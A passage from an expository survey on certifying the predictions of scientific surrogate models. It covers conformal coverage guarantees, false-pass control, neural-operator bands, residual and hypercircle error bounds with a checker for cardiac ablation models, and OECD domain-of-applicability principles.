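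Coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. Coverage is below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the lower tail determines how often a user gets an unfavourable calibration set.

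An engineer who wants more protection can take a larger error from the list. If she takes the 95th smallest of 99 instead of the 90th, coverage is at least 90% for about 97% of calibration sets. Her intervals become wider, and their average coverage rises to 95%. She can also collect more calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

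Coverage measured on a finite batch of test cases varies even more. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* shows that its exact distribution is Beta-Binomial. With 99 calibration cases and 100 test cases, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 4.2 percentage points, so a measured 85% is not evidence of a mistake.

For car simulations, 1,000 calibration cases are not feasible. Simulating even 99 would take about six million core-hours, though the engineer could set aside 99 of the 500 cars in DrivAerML and train on the rest. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the model with each candidate answer for the new case included. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) applies it to surrogates built from polynomials, which are quick to refit. Refitting a large neural network for every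 candidate answer would take far too long. The Beta distribution applies to the split method, so the paper uses it as a reference for the full method's coverage.

### Few errors among the predictions that pass

Intervals that contain the truth 90% of the time overall may do so less often for the predictions the engineer acts on. Suppose she has 1,000 predictions with 90% intervals, of which 100 miss the truth, and she keeps the 200 with the narrowest intervals. All 100 misses could be among those 200, in which case half of the intervals she relies on would be wrong, although coverage over all 1,000 is still 90%. The rank argument doesn't apply to the 200 because she did not pick them at random.

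What she wants is a limit on the false-pass rate, the share of passed predictions with a large error. Allowing a model to withhold some of its answers is called selective prediction, and the guarantee here concerns the answers it doesn't withhold. The calculation is simple if she fixes the tolerance and the cut-off in advance. Suppose 200 independent calibration cases pass the cut-off, and 4 of them have a large error. The observed false-pass rate is 2%, but she may have been lucky. To get an upper limit, she looks for the rate p at which so few errors would be a rare event:

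P(at most 4 large errors in 200 cases, if the true rate is p) = 0.05.

Solving this binomial equation gives a rate of about 4.5%. If the true rate were higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing four or fewer errors. She can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the false-pass rate is at most about 4.5%. The 95% describes the procedure. At most 5% of all engineers who follow it will state a limit that is too low.

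The limit holds only if the forecasts are independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Two hundred humidity forecasts from consecutive days cover much of the same weather, so they contain less information than 200 independent ones, and the true limit would be higher.

She may care more about the miss rate, the share of large errors that pass. To control it, she can use the class-conditional conformal prediction that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, calibrating only on predictions with large errors. If she has 99 such cases and sets the cut-off at their 90th smallest score (where a higher score is better), a new prediction with a large error has a 10% chance of scoring above it. The difficulty is finding the 99 cases, which takes about 990 simulations if one prediction in ten has a large error.

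### The price of trying many cut-offs

In practice the engineer will want to choose the cut-off after seeing the calibration data. A strict cut-off passes very few shapes and a loose one passes too many bad ones, so she might try twenty and keep the loosest whose upper limit is below 5%. This invalidates the 95% confidence, because each cut-off that is too loose has up to a 5% chance of passing the test, and trying twenty gives her more chances to approve one. If the twenty tests were independent and every cut-off were barely too loose, the chance of approving at least one would be 64%. The tests share most of their cases, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

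The simplest correction, due to Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs, so each of the twenty must pass at the 0.25% level. At that level, 4 errors in 200 give an upper limit of about 6.6% instead of 4.5%, and the cut-off that seemed good enough no longer passes.

A less conservative correction uses the order of the cut-offs. Before looking at the data, the engineer decides to test them from the strictest to the loosest, each at the full 5%, and to stop at the first failure. To approve any cut-off that is too loose, she would have to approve the first such cut-off in her sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But very strict cut-offs pass few cases, and even with no errors she needs 59 passed cases to get the upper limit below 5%. She should therefore start at a cut-off that she expects to pass more than 59.

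Learn then Test generalises this approach, and Angelopoulos and Bates give instructions for using it. For each candidate setting, the user treats "the error rate at this setting is too high" as a hypothesis, computes how surprising the calibration data would be if it were true, and corrects for the number of tests. The setting can be a cut-off or anything else the user can tune, and other measures of loss can replace the error rate. This is probably the most useful of the conformal guarantees for an issuer who publishes one cut-off for many users, because it limits the error rate itself and states the confidence in that limit separately.

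### Passing a batch of designs

The engineer with 300 candidate shapes has a slightly different problem, since all her predictions arrive together. Conformal selection, which Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès introduced for tasks such as choosing drug candidates, uses the whole batch to set the cut-off. For each new prediction, count the calibration cases that had a large error and still scored at least as well, and compute

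p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).

A small p means that predictions with large errors rarely score this well. With 99 calibration cases, the smallest possible p is 0.01, which a shape gets when it scores better than every bad calibration case.

Suppose 60 of the 300 shapes have p = 0.01. Under exchangeability, the chance that a given shape has a large error and also reaches p = 0.01 is at most 1%, so on average at most 3 of the 300 shapes do both. Three is 5% of 60, so the engineer can pass all 60 with an expected false-pass rate of at most 5%. If only 40 shapes had reached 0.01, three errors would be 7.5% of them, and she could not pass them at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use to control false discoveries among outliers, makes this comparison at every possible cut-off, and no further correction is needed.

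Yu Gui, Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren extended the method to the outputs of large general-purpose models, such as generated radiology reports, and called the extension conformal alignment. They train a model to predict whether an output is acceptable and use its score to select outputs. A surrogate's prediction with a reliability score has the same structure, so the method should carry over directly.

The 5% in conformal selection is an average over repeated batches and calibration sets. A particular batch of 60 passed shapes could contain no large errors, or eight. Learn then Test gives a firmer guarantee about a fixed cut-off, but conformal selection usually lets more predictions through.

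### Bands around a whole field

A neural operator predicts a field with thousands of values, so its user has to decide what it means for an interval to contain the truth. Recent papers use different definitions, so their "90%" figures are not comparable.

The easiest choice is to pool the points from all the calibration fields and take one quantile. Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, did this for steady heat conduction on a 32 × 32 grid, with 800 training fields, 200 calibration fields and 100 test fields. The intervals covered 89.1% of the test points and had an average width of 0.019. Without calibration, intervals of two standard deviations covered 77.2% of points when the spread came from dropout and 52.4% when it came from an ensemble of five networks. Both figures would have been about 95% if the errors had followed a bell curve with the estimated spread.

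The theory in Chin's paper is weaker than the experiment. Chin treats the 204,800 calibration points as exchangeable with the new ones, but points in one field resemble each other more than points in different fields, so the effective number of cases is much closer to 200. A related method called conformal risk control handles this correctly by treating the uncovered share of each field as a loss. With 200 calibration fields, the band must cover about 90.5% of the calibration points to guarantee an average of 90% on new fields, which is only about half a percentage point above the target.

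Pooled coverage can be 90% when nine fields in ten are covered everywhere and the tenth nowhere, which leaves the engineer with the tenth field a useless band. No correction to pooling removes this problem, so Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, calibrate on whole fields. They train one network to predict the solution and another to estimate the error at each point. For each calibration field, they find the smallest multiple of the estimated error that gives a band containing the true solution on 90% of the grid points. The multiplier is the field's single score, and they apply the split conformal rule to these scores. This guarantees that, for at least 90% of new fields, the band contains the true solution on at least 90% of the grid points.

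They tested this on Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material, and on a Navier–Stokes problem where the network predicts a later state of a swirling flow. For Darcy flow they used 2,000 fields to train the predictor, 1,000 to train the error estimator and 500 for calibration. For Navier–Stokes they used 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. They then divided the held-out fields into calibration and test sets in 3,000 different ways. Coverage centred on 90% and closely followed the Beta-Binomial distribution that the theory predicts, so the method met its guarantee without being overly cautious.

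An earlier method by Ma and colleagues (2024) covered about 98% of Darcy fields on a 60 × 60 grid because it adds a safety margin for the points between those it samples. Its bands were 1.17 times as wide on that grid and 2.37 times as wide on the coarsest one. Stent and Boullé ran everything on a laptop, and calibration, including all the repeated splits, took under three minutes. Getting the ground truth takes more resources than calibration.

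Millard, Lindemann and Baheri (2025), in *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators*, use the relative error of the whole field as the score. The guarantee therefore limits the total error but gives no information about where it occurs. For the two-dimensional Poisson equation, 90.1% of test fields had a relative error within the calibrated limit of about 0.149.

| Paper | Problem | What the 90% target counts | Observed | Size of interval |
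|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin | Heat conduction, 32 × 32 | Points, pooled over all fields | 89.1% | Average width 0.019 |
| Millard and colleagues | Poisson, 2D | Fields within a limit on total error | 90.1% | Relative error 0.149 |
| Stent and Boullé | Darcy flow, 60 × 60 | Fields with at least 90% of points covered | About 90% | Average half-width 0.00054 |
| Stent and Boullé | Navier–Stokes, 64 × 64 | Fields with at least 90% of points covered | About 90% | Average half-width 0.354 |

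The interval sizes are in different units, so they can't be used to judge which method is best. The third column is the one that matters for the car engineer. Under Stent and Boullé's guarantee, a tenth of the surface can lie outside the band in every case, and that tenth could include the small region of strong suction that she most needs to get right. Other researchers build bands that cover every grid point at once, but these must be wide enough for the worst point and may be too wide to use on difficult problems. If she only needs the drag coefficient, she would do better to compute it from each predicted field and calibrate on that one number.

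### Between the grid points

All of these guarantees apply to the grid used for calibration, while the pressure on a car body is a continuous field. Millard and colleagues try to bridge the gap by making the error on the grid imitate the error of the continuous field. They weight each squared difference by the area of its grid cell, so that the sum approximates an integral. They then assume that there is a constant c₁ > 0 such that

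c₁ × (continuous distance) ≤ (grid distance)

for any two fields. If the grid distance is below the calibrated limit τ with 90% probability, the continuous distance is below τ/c₁ with at least the same probability.

The step is valid, but the assumption can't hold for all fields. Two fields can agree at every grid point and differ in between, which makes the grid distance zero and the continuous distance positive. This can happen even when both fields are smooth, because their difference can be a ripple that crosses zero at each grid point. The assumption is reasonable only for fields that vary slowly relative to the grid spacing, and someone has to show that both the true solution and the prediction do. Millard and colleagues simply set c₁ to 1 in their experiments.

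In their own test on finer grids, they calibrated the limit at a low resolution and applied it at a higher one. Coverage was 87.8% for a one-dimensional Darcy problem but only 19.9% for the Poisson equation. They then extrapolated the limit from its trend over several resolutions. This method has no guarantee, but it restored the Darcy coverage to 90.9% and raised the Poisson coverage to 74.9%. The Poisson limit grew by only 11%, so many of the errors must have been just above the old limit.

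Stent and Boullé found the same weakness. When they ran networks calibrated on coarse grids directly on a 420 × 420 grid, coverage was zero at every calibration resolution. When they instead interpolated the coarse band onto the fine grid, coverage stayed near zero for calibration grids up to 42 × 42 and reached the target only at 84 × 84.

They do prove that if the score on the continuous field is too hard to compute, the user can calibrate on any computable number that is never smaller, and the coverage still holds. Suppose, for example, that the ratio of true to estimated error can't change by more than L per unit of distance. Each point of a 60 × 60 grid on a unit square represents a cell whose corners are about 0.012 away, so adding 0.012·L to the grid score gives a number that the ratio can't exceed anywhere in the cell. With L = 50, the Darcy factor on that grid would rise from 1.42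 to about 2.01, making the band about 40% wider. But L has to hold for the unknown true solution as well as for both networks. It has to come from a proof about the equation, because the calibration data contain only values at grid points and can't establish it.

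## A proven error bound for each prediction

The equation that governs the true field can sometimes be used to limit the error between grid points or on an unusual input, where calibration data can't. An engineer who knows the equation can put the predicted field into it, measure the residual, and prove an upper limit on the error. This requires no past cases, so the new input doesn't have to resemble any. The proof concerns only the prediction, so it works the same way whether the prediction came from a neural network, a conventional solver or a guess.

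Jabbary and Ghanavati used the residual to rank predictions of airflow. Turning the residual into an error bound also requires a constant from the theory of the equation.

### From the residual to the error

A heated rod is about the simplest example. Its temperature u(x) satisfies

−u″(x) = f(x) for 0 < x < 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0,

where f describes the heat supplied at each point. If f(x) = π² sin πx, the exact solution is u = sin πx. A real user wouldn't know the solution, but here it allows a comparison between the bound and the true error.

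Suppose a surrogate predicts v, which is also zero at both ends. Putting v into the equation leaves the residual r = f + v″, which would be zero everywhere if v were exact. Four steps lead from r to a bound on the error e = u − v:

1. Subtract the equation for v from the equation for u. This gives −e″ = r, so the error solves the same equation as the temperature, with the residual as its heat source.
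2. Multiply by e and integrate by parts. Because e is zero at both ends, ∫(e′)² dx = ∫ r·e dx.
3. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ∫ r·e dx ≤ ‖r‖·‖e‖, where ‖g‖ is the square root of ∫g² dx.
4. Apply Friedrichs' inequality, ‖e‖ ≤ C‖e′‖. A function that starts and ends at zero can't get large without a slope, and C limits how large it can get. For the interval (0,1), Damircheli (2026), in *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems*, gives C = 1/π.

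Dividing by ‖e′‖ leaves

‖e′‖ ≤ (1/π)·‖r‖.

The left side is the energy error, which measures how wrong the slope of the prediction is. The right side depends only on v and f. The factor 1/π is a stability constant, which limits how much error a residual of a given size can cause. Other equations have bounds of the same form, error ≤ stability constant × residual, with different constants.

| Prediction v | Largest error in value | Energy error | Proven bound on the energy error |
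|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 sin πx | 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| sin πx + 0.01 sin 10πx | 0.01 | 0.222 | 2.22 |

Both bounds are valid, but the second is ten times too large. For an error of the form a·sin kπx, the slope grows in proportion to k and the second derivative in proportion to k², so the bound is k times the energy error. A surrogate whose errors oscillate rapidly therefore gets a loose bound even if its values are nearly right. The bound on the largest error in value is looser still. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) derive a stability constant of 1/8 for that error on this rod in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*. This constant gives a bound of 1.23 for the second prediction, whose values are never off by more than 0.01.

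### Why a few sample points prove nothing

Physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs, learn to solve an equation by making the residual small at a finite set of points. A small residual at those points does not guarantee a small error. For example, the second prediction in the table has the residual −π² sin 10πx, which is zero at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Someone who checked only those eleven points would conclude that the prediction was perfect, even if the ripple were a thousand times as high.

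Adding more sample points doesn't solve the problem. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) constructs functions that are zero at every sample point and equal to 1 almost everywhere else, although the correct answer is zero throughout. As the number of points grows, the average error approaches 1. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for any finite set of sample points, adding a smooth bump can change the prediction at some other interior point by any amount without changing the sampled residuals. The samples alone therefore can't rule out a large error elsewhere. This doesn't show that trained networks make such errors, because a particular network may be unable to produce such a bump.

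Interval arithmetic closes the gap by evaluating the residual over whole stretches of the domain. The computer replaces x with an interval such as [0, 0.01], and each operation returns an interval that contains every possible result, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up. On [0, 0.01], sin 10πx lies between 0 and about 0.309, so the residual is at most about 3.05 in size there. If the computer covers the rod with 100 such cells and adds up the worst cases, it proves a bound of 2.43 on the energy error, compared with 2.22 from the exact integral. With 1,000 cells, the bound falls to 2.24.

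Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of a result. For x between 0 and 1, it evaluates x − x as [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. A neural network chains many operations, so the intervals can widen quickly, and verifiers need tiny cells or tighter enclosures. Hsiang and colleagues divided a one-dimensional domain into about 33 million cells to bound the residual of a network for the rod equation.

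### A second field removes the constant

Small cells remove the overestimation from interval arithmetic but not the factor of ten in the example, which comes from the stability constant. A theorem that Prager and Synge published in 1947 avoids the constant. For the rod, the user supplies a second function F, a candidate for the slope u′, which has to balance the heat supply exactly (F′ = −f). Then

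‖v′ − u′‖² + ‖u′ − F‖² = ‖v′ − F‖².

This is Pythagoras' theorem for functions. The errors of v′ and F are perpendicular, so the distance between v′ and F, which the user can compute, is at least as large as either error. For the second prediction and a slightly wrong F, π cos πx + 0.1, the bound is 0.244 and the true energy error is 0.222.

In two preprints from November 2026, Konstantinos Dovelos turns this theorem into a certificate that a separate program can check. The test problem comes from pulsed field ablation, a cardiac procedure in which an electrode touches the heart muscle and kills tissue wherever the electric field exceeds a lethal threshold. Because charge is conserved, the electric potential u satisfies ∇·(σ∇u) = 0, where σ is the conductivity of blood or muscle.

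The certificate consists of two fields. One is a potential v that has the prescribed values on the electrode and the ground, but whose current σ∇v need not conserve charge. The other is a current F that conserves charge exactly and doesn't cross insulating walls, but need not come from any potential. Only the true solution satisfies both sets of conditions at once, and the distance between the two fields limits how far either is from it:

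‖σ∇v − σ∇u‖² + ‖σ∇u − F‖² = ‖σ∇v − F‖² = η².

Here the norm divides the square of each current by σ before integrating. The true current therefore lies on a sphere of radius η/2 centered at the midpoint between σ∇v and F. Prager and Synge called this construction the hypercircle.

Rounding would normally spoil exact conservation of charge. Dovelos avoids this by storing a stream function and defining F as its curl. The divergence of a curl is zero whatever numbers the solver stored, so charge is conserved exactly even if F is inaccurate.

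The two fields also give limits on the electrode's impedance. The energy of v gives a lower limit and the energy of F an upper one, and the gap between them shrinks with η². For a well-resolved solution, the limits were 93.9502742 and 93.9502758 Ω. The gap between the limits on the field in a small piece of tissue shrinks only with η, because the checker must allow for the whole error being in that piece. For the same solution, this gap was about 2% for a typical ring of tissue 0.25 mm wide.

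### The checker and its five outcomes

The checker never runs the solver. It reads the two fields and a specification, which states the equation, the geometry, the conductivities and the boundary conditions. Dovelos (2026), in *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*, describes four steps:

1. Check that the grid fits the specified geometry.
2. Check every boundary value for exact equality with the specification. In the software's tests, changing a single value by a billionth was enough for rejection.
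3. Rebuild the polynomials that describe v and the stream function in each cell.
4. Integrate them in 256-bit ball arithmetic, a form of interval arithmetic that stores a midpoint and a radius.

A user has to trust about 1,000 lines of Python and two software libraries, but not the solver. A faster version of the checker took 1.09 seconds on a problem that took 9.5 seconds to solve, and checking time fell to 4% of solving time on the largest grid.

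A solver also reports its own value for the impedance, and the checker compares this claim with the proven limits. A run can end in five ways:

- Crashed: the solver produces no valid output.
- Rejected: the fields violate the specification, for example at a boundary, so no bound follows.
- Refuted: the claimed impedance lies outside the proven interval.
- Unsupported: the claim lies inside the interval, but the interval is too wide to prove the claim to within 0.1%.
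- Certified: the claim is correct to within 0.1% for the stated model.

An unsupported claim may still be correct. The outcome only means that the two fields don't prove it.

### Five bugs that converge

Engineers often check a simulation with a mesh study, in which they solve the problem on finer and finer grids to see whether the answer settles. Dovelos planted five one-line bugs in a correct solver and ran both a mesh study and the checker on each version. The true impedance is 93.95 Ω.

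| Planted bug | Claimed impedance (Ω) | Mesh study | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulating instead of grounded | 94.16 | Converges | Rejected |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | Converges | Rejected |
| Conductivities of muscle and blood swapped | 136.7 | Converges | Refuted (88.62–93.98) |
| Weight for rotational symmetry missing | 0.393 | Converges | Refuted (40.34–93.98) |
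| Factor of 2π missing in the current | 590.0 | Converges | Refuted (93.90–93.98) |

All five versions converge because a solver converges just as well on the wrong equation as on the right one. The first bug would be the hardest to notice, since its answer is only about 0.2% off. The checker rejected that run because the potential was not zero on the boundary that is grounded in the specification.

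The faulty solvers in the last three rows returned only a potential, so a second program, the adapter, fitted a charge-conserving current to it. The upper limit of 93.98 Ω in those rows comes entirely from the adapter. Even when the potential is set to zero everywhere except at the boundary values, the adapter produces an upper limit equal to the true impedance to four decimals. For a surrogate that returns only a potential, however, running the adapter takes about as long as the simulation that the surrogate was meant to replace.

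The checker also examined three solvers written by language models. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the one in which Dovelos later planted the bugs. The original version was correct, and the checker certified its claim. A smaller open model, Qwen 3.8, wrote the other two. One never solved the equation and left every free point at zero volts. Its claimed impedance was too small by a factor of 1.5 million, and the checker found the claim unsupported even though the program's claims converged. The other crashed. Three programs are too few to estimate how often such code fails.

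Mesh studies still give much narrower margins than proven intervals on well-designed grids. In a comparison on one solver, Dovelos found that the proven intervals for the field in two pieces of tissue were about ±0.3% and ±7%, while the mesh study's margins were about ±0.00001%. On uniform grids, which an ordinary user might choose, the mesh study failed at the electrode's edge, and its estimate there would have excluded the true value if someone had used it anyway. The proven interval was very wide but contained the true value.

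### Surrogates inside and outside their training range

An older family of surrogates has error bounds built in. In certified reduced-basis methods, which Rozza, Huynh and Patera reviewed in 2008, an engineer solves the full equation for a few parameter values and approximates each new solution as a combination of the stored ones. For each new parameter value, the software quickly computes the size of the residual and a lower limit on a stability constant, then divides the first by the second to bound the error. The bound is usually relative to a solution on a fine grid, so it doesn't include the grid's own error. Dovelos points out that the software that makes the prediction also computes the bound, whereas a separate checker doesn't have to rely on that software.

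To certify surrogates without the adapter, Dovelos trained networks that return both fields, the potential and the stream function. The first surrogate takes one input, the ratio of blood conductivity to muscle conductivity. From 17 solved cases with ratios between 1.7 and 3.75, Dovelos extracted six typical patterns for each field. A small network predicts how much of each pattern to use, and the program sets the boundary values exactly, so every prediction satisfies the specification. The second surrogate also takes the electrode length as an input and uses 12 patterns per field from 64 solved cases.

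| Surrogate | Tests | Width of the proven impedance interval | Tests covered by a 90% conformal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 6 inside the training range | At most 0.0021% | 5 |
| One input | 6 outside | 0.8–15% | 0 |
| Two inputs | 12 inside | At most 0.0019% | 12 |
| Two inputs | 8 outside | 0.27–25% | 0 |

All 32 proven intervals contained the true impedance. Inside the range, the conformal intervals were about as narrow as the proven ones, but outside it they missed the true impedance in all 14 tests. Those tests were not exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the conformal guarantee didn't apply to them, but the user would have had no warning. The proven intervals widened as the surrogate got worse, so a user with a tolerance of 1% would have known which predictions to discard.

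The one-input network also predicted the impedance directly, as a single number. These predictions were off by 0.02–0.9% inside the range and by 19–140% outside it, and the checker refuted all twelve. The impedance computed from the predicted potential was far more accurate, so a user of such a surrogate should ignore the direct output.

These results are strong but come from an easy case. The inputs are one or two numbers, and the solutions vary so regularly that a few patterns capture them. Dovelos notes that, with the patterns available, solving for the 12 coefficients directly would produce a certificate without any network. The impedance is also easier to certify than the depth of the lesion, which is what a cardiologist wants to know. For depth, the two-input surrogate produced both an upper and a lower limit in only 6 of the 12 tests inside the range. Each prediction took about a millisecond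 and each check about a second, which is slow for a surrogate but much faster than solving the problem.

Fourier neural operators, a widely used type of neural operator, did much worse. Dovelos trained one on 32 cases to predict the potential on a uniform grid with points 0.2 mm apart, then transferred its output to the checker's much finer grid. The true impedances lay between 30 and 264 Ω, but no proven lower limit exceeded 0.14 Ω. The main cause was the uniform grid, which is too coarse to resolve the sharp change at the electrode's edge. When Dovelos sampled the correct solution on that grid and transferred it in the same way, the limits were no better.

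A second operator worked directly on the checker's grid, returned both fields and was trained on the same 64 cases as the two-input surrogate. Its voltages looked accurate, with a median error of 0.36 millivolts on a 1-volt field in one test, but the proven intervals were at least a thousand times as wide as the impedance. Some cells near the electrode's corners are only a nanometre thick, and an error of 0.1 millivolts across one nanometre creates a spurious field of 100,000 volts per metre. The rod with the fine ripple has a mild form of the same problem, because its slope is wrong even though its values are almost right. The hypercircle adds no large constant here, so the wide intervals mostly reflect real errors in the predicted fields. The impedance computed from the predicted potential was 98–99% too low.

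Two remedies narrowed the intervals, but not enough to make them useful. Training on the energy error instead of the voltage error narrowed them about tenfold. Projecting the original operator's output onto the 12 patterns of the successful surrogate reduced the width inside the training range to between 0.16 and 4 times the impedance. Both operators were untuned and had few training cases, so a better one may well give useful bounds. The certificate is informative for surrogates built from the solver's own solutions, but nobody has yet shown that it is for more flexible ones.

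### What other verifiers need

The hypercircle checker differs from other recent verifiers mainly in needing only the network's output. Most of the others need the network itself, because they bound its derivatives on whole cells, so people can't use them if the issuer won't share the weights.

Hsiang and colleagues pass upper and lower bounding functions through each layer of a Fourier neural operator, so their result holds between grid points as well as on them. The residual bounds are tight, but the error bounds derived from them can be very loose. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, the proven bound on an average measure of the error was 0.0080, and the actual error was 0.0023. For the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, a residual of at most 0.283 led to an error bound of 18.03, although the largest actual error was 0.0007. The test frequency was close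 to resonance, where a small residual can cause a huge error, and the bound has to allow for that worst case.

Mukherjee and colleagues use two existing verification tools to bound the residual of a trained network, then multiply that bound by a stability constant to bound the network's error. For a two-dimensional Poisson problem, they proved an error of at most 0.0040, and the actual error was 0.0018. For a one-dimensional wave equation, the bound was 0.00047 and the actual error was 0.00025. These bounds are useful, but the residual check alone took about 45 minutes for the Poisson problem. Each network solves only one problem, with one source and one set of boundary conditions, so the method would be too slow for an engineer who tries hundreds of shapes.

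Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, do the same for the heat and wave equations, using integration rules that have their own error bounds. They also explain why the bound has to be proved after training. A theorem may show that an accurate network exists without showing that training will find it, and for some optimisation problems no algorithm can reliably get within a given distance of the best solution. They describe their estimates as true but often pessimistic.

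Damircheli studies problems with a moving boundary, such as melting ice. In a one-dimensional melting problem, the proven bound on the heat-flow error was below 27% of the size of the solution. In another problem, with no known exact solution, the computed bounds were nearly exact, but the networks were so inaccurate that the bounds had no practical value.

Engineers usually want an interval for the value at a chosen point, and the method of Anwer and colleagues comes closest to providing one. It requires the network to output coefficients on a finite-element mesh. The first step bounds the distance from the network's prediction to the solution a conventional solver would find on that mesh, and the second bounds the distance from that solution to the exact one. Anwer and colleagues make the second step fully computable only for a class of one-dimensional problems. Carrying out the first step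 exactly recovers the conventional solution, so they claim no advantage over a direct solve for a single linear problem.

*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) derives both lower and upper limits on the error for equations that describe change over time but not across space, such as those for the early growth of an epidemic. The lower limit can prove that a prediction is bad, but not when the network matches the starting value exactly, as many networks now do by design. For linear equations, the paper offers a substitute that can be used in that case.

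| Work | What the verifier reads | Equations | What the bound needs besides the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovelos | Output fields | Steady conduction | An exactly charge-conserving current |
| Anwer and colleagues | Output coefficients on a mesh | Linear and nonlinear mesh-based systems | A bound on the mesh solution's own error |
| Hsiang and colleagues | Network weights | Poisson, Helmholtz, Burgers | A stability constant |
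| Mukherjee and colleagues | The network | Poisson, heat, wave, elasticity and others | A stability constant |
| Haugen and colleagues | Network weights | Heat, wave | An energy estimate with a known constant |
| Damircheli | The network | Melting and contact problems | Friedrichs' constant and a lower limit on the material coefficient |
| Huseynov and colleagues | The predicted path and its residual | Ordinary differential equations | Growth rates in a region that contains the true and predicted paths |

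The hypercircle bound has the advantage of needing no stability constant. Dovelos also tried a more general bound, which allows a current that conserves charge only approximately but adds a penalty equal to Friedrichs' constant times the violation. When the current was constructed by the method that takes the least computation, the penalty was 3,100 on a field of size 0.10, even for the conventional solver's accurate solution. A better current would reduce the penalty, but only exact conservation removes it.

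### A stable equation, correctly stated

Without an equation there is no residual, so this position provides no error bound for the humidity forecasts or the tumour scans. Hsiang and colleagues certified a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, but they proved only that its highest predicted temperature anywhere in California, for one afternoon in July 2023, was at most 47.240 °C. The proof does not limit how far the forecast was from the actual weather.

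The equation also has to be stable. For an equation in time, if the residual is at most δ and the starting value is exact, the error at time t is at most δ(e^{μt} − 1)/μ, where μ limits how fast nearby solutions separate. With δ = 0.001 and μ = −1, solutions draw together and the error never exceeds 0.001. With μ = 1, the bound at t = 10 is 22. Chaotic systems have a positive μ, as in the second case. Hsiang and colleagues tested the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and could still bound the residual, whose jump from about 10 to about 100,000 exposed the network's failure. But they judged the worst-case error bounds too conservative to be informative. Turbulent air around a car is also chaotic, and none of these methods gives the engineer a useful bound on her pressure field.

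Even a tight bound limits error relative to the stated model, not the real world. Dovelos states that a wrong specification "is certified as faithfully as a right one". If someone swapped the two conductivities in the specification instead of in the solver, the checker would certify an impedance of about 137 Ω. The checker, the solver and the adapter also share the code that identifies boundary points, so a mistake there would affect all three.

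A proof can cover some uncertainty about the model. Dovelos combined 17 certificates to prove that, for every ratio of blood to muscle conductivity from 1.7 to 3.75, the lesion at 1,000 volts is between 3.50 and 3.75 mm deep, at the map's resolution of 0.25 mm. This assumes a lethal threshold of 700 volts per centimetre. Allowing thresholds from 600 to 800 volts per centimetre widens the depth range to 3.25–4.25 mm. Other researchers have found that no single threshold fits both the depth and the width of real lesions.

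Dovelos also compared the certified depths with an earlier model by Meckes and colleagues. For a two-electrode catheter at 500 volts, the certified depth was 2.75–3.00 mm and the earlier model gave 2.28 mm. The certificates prove that numerical error in Dovelos's calculation didn't cause the difference. It could come from the catheter's position or dimensions, which Dovelos had to assume in part; from the way tissue conducts in a strong field; or from numerical error in the earlier model. The lesions measured in living tissue averaged 2.25 mm deep (95% confidence interval 1.35–3.14 mm), which is compatible with both models.

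## A documented judgement for a stated use

Dovelos's proofs put bounds on the depth of a lesion in a model of heart tissue. These bounds may be narrow enough to compare two electrode designs. A doctor choosing a voltage for a patient also needs to know how closely the model matches living tissue, and someone has to decide how close the match must be. On the fourth view, a certificate should record this decision and the evidence for it.

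### The same error rate in two decisions

Suppose a surrogate has a 2% chance of a large error on a new car shape. The engineer can act on the prediction, or she can pay c for a simulation that would reveal the error. If an undetected error costs her L, acting without the simulation is cheaper on average when

p · L < c, or p < c/L,

where p is the probability of a large error. Let the simulation cost $2,000. In early screening, a bad prediction might waste $10,000 of work, so she can accept any p below 20%. If she is about to order production tools and an error would cost $2 million, the limit is 0.1%. The surrogate's 2% is ample for screening and twenty times too high for tooling. The difference comes entirely from L, which depends on the decision, so no score computed from the input and the prediction can include it.

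A bare number also leaves out how it was produced. An issuer who tries twenty cut-offs and reports the best one can print the same "95% confidence" as an issuer who fixed one cut-off in advance. The engineer can tell them apart only if someone recorded how each issuer chose the cut-off.

### Chemicals inside and outside a model's domain

Chemical regulators have used this approach for about two decades. They sometimes accept a model's prediction of a property such as toxicity, computed from a chemical's molecular structure, in place of an animal test. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for such models. A model should have:

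1. a defined endpoint, such as the concentration that kills half of a group of fish within 96 hours;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive power;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The domain of applicability is the range of chemicals for which the developers expect the model to predict reliably. One common way to draw its boundary uses leverage, h, which measures how far a chemical lies from the average of the training set. For a linear model with one input x and n training chemicals,

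h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

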